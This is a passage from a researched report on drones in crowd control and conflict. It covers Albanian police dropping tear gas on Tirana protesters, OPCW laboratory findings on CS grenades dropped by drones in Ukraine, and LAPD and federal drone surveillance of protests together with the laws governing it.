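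That autumn a drone lost control and crashed during a student protest outside the prime minister's office. Police moved in with gas and water immediately afterward. Mesazhi's *Policia përdor dron për të hedhur gaz lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* states in its headline that police were using a drone to drop tear gas on protesters, but its text mentions only a suspicion.

An opposition member of parliament, Erald Kapri, then asked the head of the state police, Skënder Hita, who had provided the drones that released tear gas. In Albeu's *New equipment for dispersing protesters*, Hita says the drones, water cannon and rifles at the protests had cost the state nothing because partner police forces had donated them. Tv Klan's *Protestat, Hita nxjerr fotot e policëve të dëmtuar* quotes him in Albanian as saying that the equipment came from partner forces but was not a donation. If they lent it, a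 foreign police force may still own the drones that Albanian officers flew. Hita does not name a country in either version.

On 28 November, Albania's Independence Day, thousands of people gathered peacefully in Skanderbeg Square. ATV (2026), a broadcaster in Bosnia and Herzegovina, reports that smaller groups of masked people later threw stones and petrol bombs at police and attacked government buildings. Police used water cannon and rubber bullets, and released tear gas from the ground and from drones.

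In 24 Ore's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët*, a journalist at the scene described repeated drone flights. Sky News Arabia (2026) cites video from the newspaper Panorama showing the gas falling over the square. Reuters also reported that a drone was used there, according to the Ukrainian site Novyny.LIVE (2026). Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it in the street, as shown in video cited by the Austrian news site Kosmo (2026).

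The gas did not clear the square quickly. Protesters were still there at five in the afternoon, and a social media post in 24 Ore's article says they did not disperse. Photographs from al-Aqsa, however, show people running. The crowd, the wind, the space or the amount of gas may explain the difference.

UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) gives the date as 29 November and reports that there was no official confirmation that drones were used to drop tear gas. The date is probably wrong, because social media posts with the footage date from the 28th. Hita had, however, already listed drones among the police equipment at protests when asked about drones that released gas, although his quoted answer does not mention gas. His answer, the video and the journalist's account together make it very likely that the police were responsible.

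In *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, Sula (2026) calls this the Albanian police's first use of tear gas drones, but Kapri's question and the earlier crash make that doubtful.

The published numbers of injured people range from 30 to 61:

| Source | Injured | Origin of the figure | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATV | 30 | Health ministry | 9 police officers, 12 protesters, 6 media workers and 3 passers-by; first reports gave 8 |
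| Sky News Arabia | 35 | Health ministry, Saturday evening | Includes a police officer and two journalists |
| Kosmo and Novyny.LIVE | 47 | Health ministry | Includes police, protesters and journalists; Novyny.LIVE adds a member of parliament |
| UNN | 61 | Local media | No breakdown |

The ministry probably raised its figure as more people sought treatment. That does not explain why ATV's total of 30 includes nine police officers while Sky News Arabia, which gives a total of 35, mentions only one. UNN's higher number may include a second demonstration on 29 November. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026), which covers both days, reports dozens of injured people and one protester in critical condition.

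None of these figures shows how many people the drones hurt. Kosmo reports that rubber bullets, water cannon or tear gas grenades hit several journalists, but it does not say whether any of the grenades came from drones.

Koha Jonë (2026), an Albanian newspaper, describes a photograph of a downed device labelled SPECRYS, the name of the Israeli firm that supplies the release system for Israel's gas drones. The newspaper cautions that the label does not prove that the firm made the drone. The label could belong to an attachment on another company's aircraft, and a police force in a third country could have bought the equipment and passed it on. Koha Jonë found no public evidence for a claim spreading on social media that the Israeli government had helped to suppress the protest. It asked the authorities whether the device belonged to the state police, how they had obtained it and what rules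 governed its use.

The European Union has called for an investigation into alleged excessive force by police during the protests. Members of parliament argued about the police's use of force in the human rights committee on 2 December. In Albeu's *Debate in committee*, the committee's opposition chair cites the Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that had called the police violence disproportionate. A member of the governing party replies that the police had taken immediate measures against individual officers. The argument was mainly about petrol bombs and a rubber bullet that had struck a member of parliament. An inquiry into the drones would also have to establish who ordered each drop and what the operator could see.

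### Injuries from tear gas

*Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Rohini Haar and colleagues, 2017) combined 31 studies from 11 countries, covering 5,131 injured people. Two of them died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. Of the 9,261 injuries recorded, about three-quarters were minor, 17 per cent moderate and 8.7 per cent severe. Injuries from direct hits by canisters and other projectiles were severe more often (63 of 231, or 27 per cent) and included major head injuries and loss of sight.

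These percentages do not measure the risk to an average person in a gassed crowd. Someone who coughs for twenty minutes and goes home rarely appears in a medical study, so severe injuries probably make up a larger share of published cases than of all cases. But people who fear arrest may avoid hospitals, and their injuries then go uncounted. In 2023 Physicians for Human Rights and its partners reported that tear gas and other chemical irritants had injured more than 119,000 people since 2015. That total also depends on which incidents doctors and researchers wrote up.

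Haar and colleagues also found that long exposure, enclosed spaces and larger quantities of gas made injuries worse. A drone could worsen these conditions by releasing gas in the middle of a crowd, where people have the furthest to walk and the most people in their way. It could also improve them if an operator used the camera to place a small amount of gas near an open exit. Their review predates the first widespread use of these drones in Gaza, so it cannot show which effect is more common.

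### A canister falling on someone's head

A tear gas grenade of the kind used in Chandigarh weighs around 200 grams. Suppose one falls 30 metres and air resistance plays no part. Its energy on landing equals its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the height, and its speed follows from the same height:

energy = 0.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 30 m ≈ 59 joules

speed = √(2 × 9.81 m/s² × 30 m) ≈ 24 metres per second

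That is about 87 kilometres an hour. A cricket ball bowled at nearly 100 kilometres an hour has about the same energy, and batters wear helmets against it.

US Army researchers in the 1970s produced a scale for blunt projectiles that people still quote in debates about police weapons. It rates impacts below about 20 joules as low hazard and those between about 40 and 120 joules as dangerous. The falling canister is in the dangerous range. The scale is only a rough guide to head injuries, which also depend on the object's shape, where it hits and whether the blow is square or glancing. For example, a hard metal edge concentrates the force on a small area of bone.

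As a rough estimate, air resistance would reduce the energy of a canister 6 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres long by between a fifth and two-fifths, depending on how it tumbles. That would leave about 36 to 47 joules, near the bottom of the dangerous range.

A grenade thrown 30 metres by hand at the most efficient angle lands with about 29 joules of energy, ignoring the thrower's height and air resistance. The canister dropped from 30 metres hits with about twice that energy, and from 15 metres the two would be equal. A drone also drops its load steeply onto heads and shoulders, while people facing the police may see a thrown grenade coming and step aside.

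A parachute would soften the impact. In 2015 Desert Wolf was planning an upgraded Skunk that would drop grenades by parachute, which the company expected to reduce "collateral damage on the ground". A 200-gram canister falling at an assumed 5 metres per second would land with only 2.5 joules of kinetic energy. But the wind would have longer to push it off course, so it would probably be less accurate than one dropped without a parachute.

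The aircraft is a greater danger than its load if it falls. A 5-kilogram drone dropping from 30 metres would hit the ground with about 1,470 joules of energy, 25 times as much as the canister, again ignoring air resistance. In Tirana, one drone crashed on its own before protesters brought down another. Reports of these incidents mention no injuries from the falling aircraft.

### Are drones more accurate, and do they protect officers?

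Police in Chandigarh and Lucknow, like ISPRA, presented accuracy as a main advantage of their drones. A hovering drone may well put a canister closer to a chosen spot than an officer throwing one over a barricade while dodging stones. But people can move while the canister falls. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 3.5 metres in the two and a half seconds it takes to fall 30 metres. After the canister lands, the gas drifts to people the operator did not target.

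Accuracy also depends on the choice of target. The clearest recorded examples are the tent and the field hospital in Gaza. A camera is of little help if the operator does not recognise who is below or does not care. The Chandigarh inspector general mentioned that officers can turn a drone back, which addresses this problem better than accurate aim does, but only if they use the option. The Hindustan Times does not report whether they ever have.

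The claim that drones make officers safer is easier to believe, at least when applied to the person who would otherwise throw the gas, but officers at the barricades still face stones. In Chandigarh, eight officers were injured on a day when police had the drone available, and most of the gas still came from officers within throwing distance. ATV's report lists nine injured officers in Tirana. Without the drones, the numbers might have been higher or the same. Gas from overhead might even have made some protesters angrier.

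Journalists are most likely to report a drone when it is new, when it hits the wrong people or when protesters destroy it. Uneventful uses can go unreported, and so can injuries in places that few reporters reach. Therefore, nobody can work out from these cases how often police use gas drones or what share of drops hurt someone.

Comparing drones with hand-thrown gas would require separate records of how many canisters police used with each method, where the canisters landed and what injuries followed. The Chandigarh police had an unusual chance to collect these records because they used both methods on the same crowd on the same day, but the Hindustan Times gives only a combined total of 100 shells.

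## Laboratory findings on tear gas dropped by drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian border guards found seven gas grenades at their posts in 2024 and 2025, and independent laboratories have tested their contents. These grenades are better documented than those used by tear gas drones at protests, since published accounts of protests rarely show where a particular canister landed. Investigators examined the Ukrainian grenades this closely because using tear gas in combat is illegal, even though police may lawfully use it on rioters.

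### The rule and the reasons for it

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Riot control agents such as CS are not on its lists of controlled chemicals, but member states promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, as long as the types and quantities suit that purpose.

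The rule therefore depends on what the gas is used for. Soldiers who use CS to stop a riot in a prison camp are arguably enforcing the law. The treaty does not define "method of warfare", so governments can argue about checkpoints and occupied towns, but using CS to take a trench on the front line is clearly a method of warfare.

Soldiers may not use tear gas on an enemy, even though they may kill him with a shell, partly because armies use gas together with other weapons. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that Ukraine alleges Russia regularly uses tear gas to force soldiers out of buildings and trenches and then attacks them. A person who runs from tear gas in a street usually escapes the danger, but a soldier who runs from it in a trench may run into gunfire. American troops used CS tear gas in a similar way in Vietnam, against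 fighters in tunnels and bunkers.

Soldiers under attack also cannot tell at once which gas they are breathing, so they may mistake CS for something lethal and retaliate with a worse chemical. French troops used tear gas in 1914, and within a year Germany released lethal chlorine gas at Ypres, in April 1915, though the first did not necessarily cause the second. A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because an army forbidden to fight with tear gas has little excuse to stock gas shells or practise firing them.

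The main objection is that gas could sometimes save lives, for example when fighters hide among civilians. A 1975 US presidential order allows American forces to use riot control agents defensively in such cases. Police without gas may use firearms instead, which is an argument for letting them keep it.

Russia and Ukraine disagree about what happened, but Russia does not dispute that the ban exists. Its state news agency, TASS, noted in its coverage of the first laboratory findings that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned CS in war.

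### Who took the samples and who checked them

The accusation that Russia dropped tear gas on Ukrainian soldiers from a drone combines three claims. Chemists can establish whether the tear gas CS was in the trench. Investigators need witnesses, video or wreckage to show that a drone brought it. They also need evidence about the pilot, such as radio signals, orders, supply records or the unit's own footage, to show which side flew the drone.

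In May 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) called both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent. Ukraine later asked for technical assistance visits, in which OPCW experts examined evidence Ukraine had already collected.

The first case came from a border guard post near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW (2024) reported that on 20 September 2024, five guards heard a drone and, a few minutes later, something hitting the ground. The guard who went to look found a silver canister in the trench. He smelled something pungent, began to salivate heavily and left. His eyes watered for about five minutes.

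Two days later, investigators from the Security Service of Ukraine filmed themselves collecting the grenade, soil from a dark splash beside it, and soil from about 10 metres away for comparison. The OPCW team received the samples in sealed packages and checked the seals. It also examined the times, places and devices recorded in the photo and video files, looked at messages on witnesses' phones, and interviewed four people with only an interpreter present.

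Staff at the OPCW's laboratory then dissolved the grenade's contents in solvents and divided the extracts and soil into portions. The OPCW's director-general chose two laboratories from its approved network, and they analysed the portions independently. The OPCW refers to them only as "designated laboratories".

These checks make it hard to swap a sample after investigators have collected it. They offer less protection against someone planting the grenade before the investigators arrived. To assess that possibility, the OPCW had to rely on dated messages and on witnesses who serve one side in the war.

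The evidence from the second visit, which covered three incidents in October 2024, was less straightforward. Under heavy shelling, guards at Illinka moved three grenades to a safer spot, despite orders to leave them alone. The OPCW (2025) team used photographs with verified dates to confirm that investigators later collected the same grenades. It could not verify the date of another photograph, which a guard said he had taken on 2 October. The OPCW disclosed both problems, which makes the rest of its account easier to trust.

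### What the laboratories found

Over three visits, the OPCW received 19 samples from five incidents. Seven were grenades of the same type, about 10 centimetres long and marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic. The two laboratories found the tear gas CS in six of them. The seventh had burned, and both laboratories found compounds in it that CS leaves behind, but only one found CS itself, at a very low level.

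CS reacts with water to form 2-chlorobenzaldehyde and malononitrile. Manufacturers also use these two chemicals to make CS, so finding 2-chlorobenzaldehyde alone is weaker evidence than finding CS. This matters for one soil sample from 14 October 2024, in which one laboratory reported 2-chlorobenzaldehyde but neither laboratory reported CS.

Investigators also took five comparison samples 5 to 20 metres from the grenades. Three contained none of the chemicals the laboratories were looking for. One laboratory found a trace of CS in each of the remaining two samples, but the other laboratory found none in either. The CS was therefore concentrated around the grenades, as expected if the grenades had released it. Wind or boots could have carried the traces away from the grenades.

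These results confirm the first claim, that CS was in the grenades and on the ground beside them. The Moscow Times (2024) quotes the OPCW as saying that this was the first confirmation of a riot control gas in an area of active fighting in Ukraine. Russia's mission to the OPCW later told TASS that the organisation had found CS in "some alleged trophies". The mission was questioning where the objects came from, but it did not dispute the chemical findings.

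The laboratories also searched for the chemicals listed in the treaty, including chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The US State Department said in May 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin in Ukraine. The published results list only CS, related compounds and explosives, so they do not support the American statement, but five incidents are too few to refute it.

### Evidence that a drone carried the grenades

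In four of the five incidents, witnesses heard a drone but did not report seeing one. On 2 October, guards near the village of Mariivka ran for a dugout and heard the "clap" they associated with a drone releasing its load, then heard the drone fly away. On 14 October, a guard at Illinka heard a drone and then a sound like an empty jar hitting the ground. He later found two grenades taped together.

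The guards at Illinka said that the opposing troops were about 8 kilometres away, across a dry river. That is too far to throw a grenade, so if these grenades came from the other side, something must have carried them. The distance and the sounds make a drone the most likely explanation, but this inference does not depend on the laboratory findings.

The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes the best evidence, which comes from the post near Mariivka on 28 February 2025. A guard intercepted the video from an approaching first-person-view drone and recognised the power lines across the Dnieper in it. The head of his group ran outside and shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. The guard's screen showed grass and then went dark as the wreck caught fire. Two men put out the fire and found the drone's body, a battery and two gas grenades. Guards photographed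 the scene within about an hour, and the OPCW verified when the pictures were taken.

One laboratory found a very low level of CS on the drone's frame. This adds little evidence that the drone had carried the gas, because smoke from the grenades could have contaminated the frame after the crash. Soil sampled 15 metres away on the same visit contained a trace of CS. The witnesses and photographs are better evidence that the drone had carried the gas. However, the drone crashed before it could drop the gas grenades on a post, so the incident shows only that it was carrying them towards one.

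### Who flew the drones?

The OPCW did not try to trace the grenades. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes its explanation that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, goes further and treats the first CS finding as implicating Russia. The finding is consistent with that conclusion, but a chemical test cannot show who flew the drone.

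Some circumstances point to Russia. The posts faced Russian-held territory across the river, and the intercepted video showed power lines that run between the two banks.

On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published its own investigation of the September 2024 incident, which Quell describes as the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they also traced the grenade to a Russian state-owned company that mass-produces the type, which then goes to a military arsenal and on to units at the front. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian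 Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026).

The supply chain shows who made the grenade but not necessarily who dropped it, because armies capture and reuse each other's weapons. The video matters more because it could show both the drop and whose camera recorded it. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, says the 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The channel's deletion makes the video harder to authenticate but does not prove it was fabricated. A useful test would be to compare the trench and the grenade's position in the video with those in the film investigators made there two days after the incident.

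The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures for handling the evidence met its standards, but it has not said who was responsible. The British government accepts Ukraine's conclusions, but in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* it still asks for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". The 34 countries and the European Union that called on Russia on 25 November to stop also ask for this, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

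Western governments also blame Russia on the basis of intelligence. The Straits Times cites intelligence findings from July 2025 that Russian forces were using gas to drive soldiers into the open and then firing on them. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*. Outsiders cannot check intelligence findings as they can a laboratory report.

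Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Tarabrin says that Russia regularly records Ukrainian use of chloropicrin, riot control agents and other toxic chemicals. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Ukraine Using and Mass Producing Chemical Weapons* (2025) that Russia asked the OPCW for technical help in July 2025, after saying it had found improvised bombs containing toxic chemicals. Russia's accusations should be tested in the same way as Ukraine's, but TASS's account of Tarabrin's speech mentions only the request and no laboratory results.

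Russian forces very probably flew the drones. The direction of the threat, the type of grenade and the video all support this, and staging five incidents would have required many guards and investigators to keep their accounts and phone records consistent. But almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, and the laboratories did not test it.

### Ukraine's count of incidents

Ukraine has reported far more incidents than the OPCW's findings are based on. UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* gives the foreign ministry's 30 November 2026 figure of 14,189 cases since February 2023, after which 3,664 soldiers sought medical help. Earlier totals come from *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), by Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, and from its statements of November 2024 and October 2025. The monthly averages below are rough calculations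 from these totals.

| Date of total | Cases so far | Average per month since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 4,950 | About 235, counted from February 2023 |
| October 2025 | Almost 11,000 | About 550 |
| March 2026 | More than 12,500 | About 300 |
| 30 November 2026 | 14,189 | About 200 |

Ukraine's delegation links the early growth in use to Russia's introduction of RG-Vo grenades at the end of 2023. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield* that use remained "consistently high" in the first half of 2026. The totals suggest that use had fallen well below its peak by then, unless soldiers had begun to report fewer cases or officials had changed how they counted them.

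The totals include all munitions with hazardous chemicals, including improvised devices, not only those dropped by drones or containing CS. The Kyiv Independent reports that the chemical was identified in only 15 of 323 cases in October 2024. The OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from five incidents, at posts about 1,400 metres apart. Five incidents along one short stretch of river are not enough to establish how many of the other 14,000 reports are correct.

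The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW (2026) attributes part of this gap to the use of drones, which deliver small amounts of chemical to precise places, often enclosed ones, where investigators struggle to collect evidence quickly. In September 2024, the border guards at Illinka waited two days for investigators. After the attack of 12 October, they waited a week because shelling kept the team away.

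## Flight records of drones watching protests

The Los Angeles Police Department and Skydio publish data on when and where the department's drones flew. In April 2026 The Intercept reported that John Wiseman, a software engineer who researches flight data, had used these records to trace drones to two large protests.

### Two protests in Los Angeles

On 31 January 2026, thousands of people marched through downtown Los Angeles in the "ICE Out" protest against deportation raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). LAPD drones flew at least 31 times to watch it. On 28 March, they flew 32 times over the area of a "No Kings" rally, where tens of thousands protested against the Trump administration.

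The drones began circling the March rally at 2 p.m., and the flights continued until 9. Police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30, after nine of the 32 flights had begun. They later arrested 75 people, 74 of them only for failing to leave. Wiseman's heat map shows that the drones lingered over the Metropolitan Detention Center (a federal jail) and a street corner in nearby Little Tokyo.

The timing on 31 January is less clear. Futurism's *The Number of Drones Being Deployed to Surveil Anti-Trump Protestors Is Staggering* puts that day's dispersal order at about 9:30 p.m., but neither it nor The Intercept gives the drones' take-off times. DroneXL claims that the drones arrived hours before any crime at both protests, but the published data do not support this for January. Even in March, the time of the dispersal order does not show when the first crime occurred, since someone could have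 committed one earlier.

The Intercept does not set out Wiseman's method step by step. AH Datalytics' *About the data*, which accompanies a collection of police drone logs, explains that Skydio hosts its customers' dashboards as a public map service and that software can read the data directly. Several of these dashboards list the coordinates of each flight's full track. A researcher can use them to find the flights that crossed a protest's route that day and shade a map by how long the drones spent in each place. No American law requires departments to publish drone flights, and each department chooses which ones to release, so a count from these logs is a minimum.

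The number of launches is also a poor measure of how many drones were overhead at once. AH Datalytics' *Los Angeles Police Department, CA* lists 9,810 flights between July 2025 and early September 2026, with a median length of 12 minutes. If each of the 32 flights on 28 March lasted 12 minutes, they totalled 6.4 hours, an average of about one drone in the air at a time over the seven hours. If each lasted half an hour, the average was slightly more than two.

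Flight records from 2 September 2026 show how police can keep watch in relays. Eight flights under one case number took off in pairs, roughly every 14 minutes, between 11:57 and 12:41. The first six lasted 16 to 20 minutes each, so two drones probably stayed over the scene while others flew out to replace them. The log labels seven of the flights "Officer Request" and one "Radio Call". It describes the event only as "100", so readers can tell that police watched something for most of an hour, but not what it was.

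### What the police had promised

The civilian Police Commission approved wider use of drones in June 2025, shortly after large protests in the city. Critics had accused officers of using force against the whole crowd in response to attacks by a few agitators. One commissioner, Teresa Sanchez Gordon, asked for assurance that police would not use recordings against people lawfully exercising their rights. Officials replied that the drones would not track demonstrators who were not committing crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD allowed to use drones as 'first responders' under new program* (2025). The same policy allowed police to monitor mass protests for safety, so the flights did not in themselves violate it.

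LAist's *LAPD to use drones for routine emergency response calls* made the limits on filming protests sound stricter than they were. It listed recording First Amendment assemblies, which are gatherings protected by the US Constitution, among the prohibited uses. But the LAPD's policy, as quoted in LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026), forbids recording them only "for the purpose of identifying participants not engaged in unlawful conduct". Under that wording, police may film a peaceful march to estimate its size.

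The LAPD's web page *Drone as First Responder* tells residents that officers are "not interested in recording you" unless the resident is committing a crime or under investigation for one. It also says the camera starts recording when the drone reaches the location or person of interest. Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs told The Intercept that at protests, "We do not document or record unless there is a crime occurring." These statements can all be true only if protests are an exception to the department's usual practice.

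Jacobs also said that 99 per cent of protest flights followed a commander's report of a crime in progress, though at times the department just wanted to see the size of a crowd. The following week Detective Michael Hackman, who manages the drone programme, told the Police Commission that the drones provided "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments" over peaceful protests. He mentioned one flight on 28 March that responded to a report of someone possibly throwing objects, but did not say whether the drone had recorded the crowd.

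The flight data do not show when a camera was recording, so nobody can tell from them whether the police kept their promises about recording. Officers can also watch the live video without saving it. The LAPD keeps any footage it does record indefinitely. The 99 per cent claim would be easier to check, because nearly every flight in the department's log has a case number, which an auditor with the dispatch records could use to look up what prompted the flight. Jacobs declined to explain why the drones reached the March rally so early.

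The Texas state police released a spreadsheet of their drone flights over No Kings protests and, DroneLife (2025) reported, promised not to use the images to identify or investigate anyone. The spreadsheet lists "Providing Security at a Large Public Event" as the reason for most flights, which applies to a whole gathering rather than a suspected crime. In New York, police used drone footage of an October 2025 march to identify and arrest protesters, according to DroneXL.

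### Federal drones over American cities

The federal government has flown much larger drones over protests. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) normally uses its unarmed Predator B drones, propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about 20 metres, to watch the border. In May 2020 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that one was circling over Minneapolis during protests against the police killing of George Floyd. CBP then confirmed the flight, according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2020).

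The letter gives an altitude of 20,000 feet, but Privacy International's *US CBP releases aerial surveillance video of Minneapolis protests* gives 6,000 feet and a flight time of 90 minutes. It also notes that the video mostly shows clouds, so the flight apparently collected little of use.

It was also a small part of the operation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, logged at least 270 hours of surveillance over 15 cities where people were protesting, according to *Concern grows over extent of monitoring of protests in US cities*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. That total includes flights by helicopters and crewed planes. Video went live to control centres and then into a network called "Big Pipe", from which other federal agencies and local police could retrieve it for later investigations. Flight logs do not show this later use. POGO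 reports that CBP's policy required deletion after five years, and that the DHS inspector general had found CBP's safeguards for surveillance data inadequate.

Predator drones flew over Los Angeles in June 2025, when protests against ICE raids turned violent several times. At first they flew without a callsign, the name controllers and flight trackers usually use to identify an aircraft. An aviation enthusiast found them by listening to air traffic control. 404 Media's *DHS Flew Predator Drones Over LA Protests, Audio Shows* describes a recording in which a controller warns "TROY703" about another "TROY" Q-9 eight miles ahead at about 23,000 feet. The Predator B's military designation is MQ-9. CBP acknowledged the flights after reporters compared the audio with flight data, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*.

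CBP said it was supporting ICE and other federal agencies. It denied being "engaged in surveillance of First Amendment activities", in a statement quoted in a letter from members of Congress that Senator Markey's office published. On 10 June, however, DHS posted drone footage of what it called "LA rioters". According to palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*, it was unclear whether a Predator had filmed the footage. The denial may accurately describe the agency's purpose, but a camera pointed at a crowd also films peaceful protesters.

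### France: from a court ban to a permit

French courts stopped police drones twice in 2020, and parliament later authorised them under a permit system. The first case began when Paris police used drones to check that people were obeying the coronavirus lockdown. The police said the drones flew high, used wide-angle views and recorded nothing. On 18 May 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ordered the police to stop. The drones had zoom lenses and could fly lower, so they could capture images of identifiable people. Under French law this counted as processing personal data, and no legal text authorised it.

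Paris police then added software that blurred the people in the video and went on filming demonstrations. On 22 December the court ordered them to stop this too, because the drone captured clear images and sent them to a police server before the software blurred them. The court also said that the authorities had not shown why they needed drones to keep gatherings safe. Both rulings were based on what the equipment could collect, regardless of how officers said they used it. On that reasoning, an assurance like the LAPD's that its officers are "not interested" in peaceful protesters would not have satisfied the court.

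Parliament passed a law to authorise the drones, but in May 2021 the Constitutional Council struck down its drone provisions for lack of safeguards. A narrower law followed in January 2022, and a decree in April 2023 put it into effect. The Conseil d'État declined to suspend the decree in May 2023.

Police who want to film a demonstration with drones must now apply to the prefect, the central government's representative in the area. They must state why they need the drones, how many cameras they want, and where and when the drones would fly. The law permits this only for gatherings likely to cause serious disorder. The Constitutional Council added that the prefect must first check that less intrusive methods would not work or would put officers in serious danger. The prefect's order sets the area and the maximum number of cameras, and expires when the gathering ends. Police may not record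 sound or use facial recognition on the drone, and must delete recordings within seven days unless they need them for legal or disciplinary proceedings.

The system has a weakness, because the prefect is also responsible for public order and no independent judge approves the flight in advance. Opponents can ask an administrative court for an urgent suspension, but if the order appears the evening before a march, they have only hours to do so.

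French and Californian records also contain different information. A prefect's published order gives the official reason for filming, the area and the time limit, but not whether a drone flew. The LAPD's log shows the flight but gives only a label for the reason. An outsider would need both kinds of record to check whether police stayed within their permission.

### Courts and legislators in the United States

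American courts have given protesters less help. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the US Army's monitoring of lawful political activity discouraged them from taking part. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a feeling of being deterred, without a more specific harm, did not entitle them to sue. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used planes to photograph most of the city each day. It did so because the photographs let police retrace people's movements over weeks, so the ruling would not clearly cover a drone that watches one march.

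After the Predator flights, Representative Jimmy Gómez of Los Angeles introduced a bill to restrict the federal government's use of drones over demonstrators. The city council endorsed it unanimously in September 2025, and palabra reported later that year that the bill was still in committee. As palabra describes it, the bill would not cover the LAPD's drones. The council later accepted a donation of more than $2 million to expand the police drone fleet.

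In *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (September 2026), opponents of a draft police drone policy urged San Francisco's police commission to reject it. 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* reports that the commission resisted approving the policy, which critics said would have allowed surveillance of constitutionally protected activities.

### Do the flights make protests safer?

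Police say that drones help them find injured people, direct officers, spot danger early and gather evidence against violent individuals. The LAPD lists officer safety and evidence for prosecutions among its aims, and DHS also cited officer safety in Los Angeles. All of these benefits are plausible. For example, a commander who can see which ten people are throwing bottles has less reason to clear a whole street.

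The available figures mostly concern emergency calls. The Los Angeles Times' *Drones join LAPD helicopters in city skies for standoffs, chases — and surveillance* (2026) cites officials who said drones reached the scene before officers about half the time and allowed police to cancel other units in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Arriving first is less useful at a protest, where officers are usually present already. None of these figures measures how many injured protesters drones helped to find or how many stone-throwers they correctly identified.

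Officers can be unsure what they are looking at even when a drone gives them a good view. In one Los Angeles case, a drone helped police find a man on a roof who was putting a dark object into his backpack. They believed it was a handgun, but when they arrested him they found a replica.

The Criminal Law and Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed first-responder drones and recommended against buying them, citing a lack of evidence for their benefits. It compared how often police solved crimes under high and low drone use, but acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of the drones from other causes. The comparison therefore does not show that drones are useless, and it did not test their value at protests.

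The arrests on 28 March do not establish whether the drones helped police either. Almost all were for refusing to leave, which an officer on the ground can see without a drone. But the drones may have helped commanders in ways that do not appear in arrest figures. A proper test would compare similar protests with and without drones, measuring injuries on both sides, how much force police used against bystanders, and how many charges for violence held up in court.

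### Do they keep people away?

Opponents of San Francisco's policy say it would discourage protest. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point about the federal aircraft in 2020, arguing that people who see one overhead cannot know what technology it carries. These are reasonable concerns, but neither statement includes an estimate of how many people stay home as a result.

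Research on other kinds of surveillance gives some support. In *The Impacts of State Surveillance on Political Assembly and Association* (2008), by the sociologist Amory Starr and colleagues, American activists described people leaving groups or becoming reluctant to join them because of police monitoring. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, some Londoners, especially younger ones, said they would avoid events where police used live facial recognition. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney measured behaviour instead of asking about it, and found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about American internet surveillance in June 2013.

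Together, these studies make it likely that surveillance deters some people from lawful political activity, but they do not show how large the effect of a drone over a march would be. The activists had experienced several kinds of monitoring, people who say in a survey that they would stay away may still go, and reading an encyclopedia differs from joining a march with friends.

Attendance figures alone cannot show whether police drones affect turnout. Tens of thousands came to the March rally in Los Angeles, but nobody knows how many would have come without the drones, or how many people knew that police would fly them. Small drones are harder to notice and identify than police helicopters. Researchers could survey potential protesters before a march, tell a randomly chosen half that police plan to film it from the air, and later ask both groups whether they went. That would measure the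 effect of expecting a drone, including on people who decided to stay home.

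## Combat filmed by drones as journalism and as evidence

The Los Angeles flight logs show where police drones went but not what they filmed. In drone footage from a war, viewers can usually see what happened, such as a car exploding, but it may be hard to find out where it happened, who filmed it and what came before.

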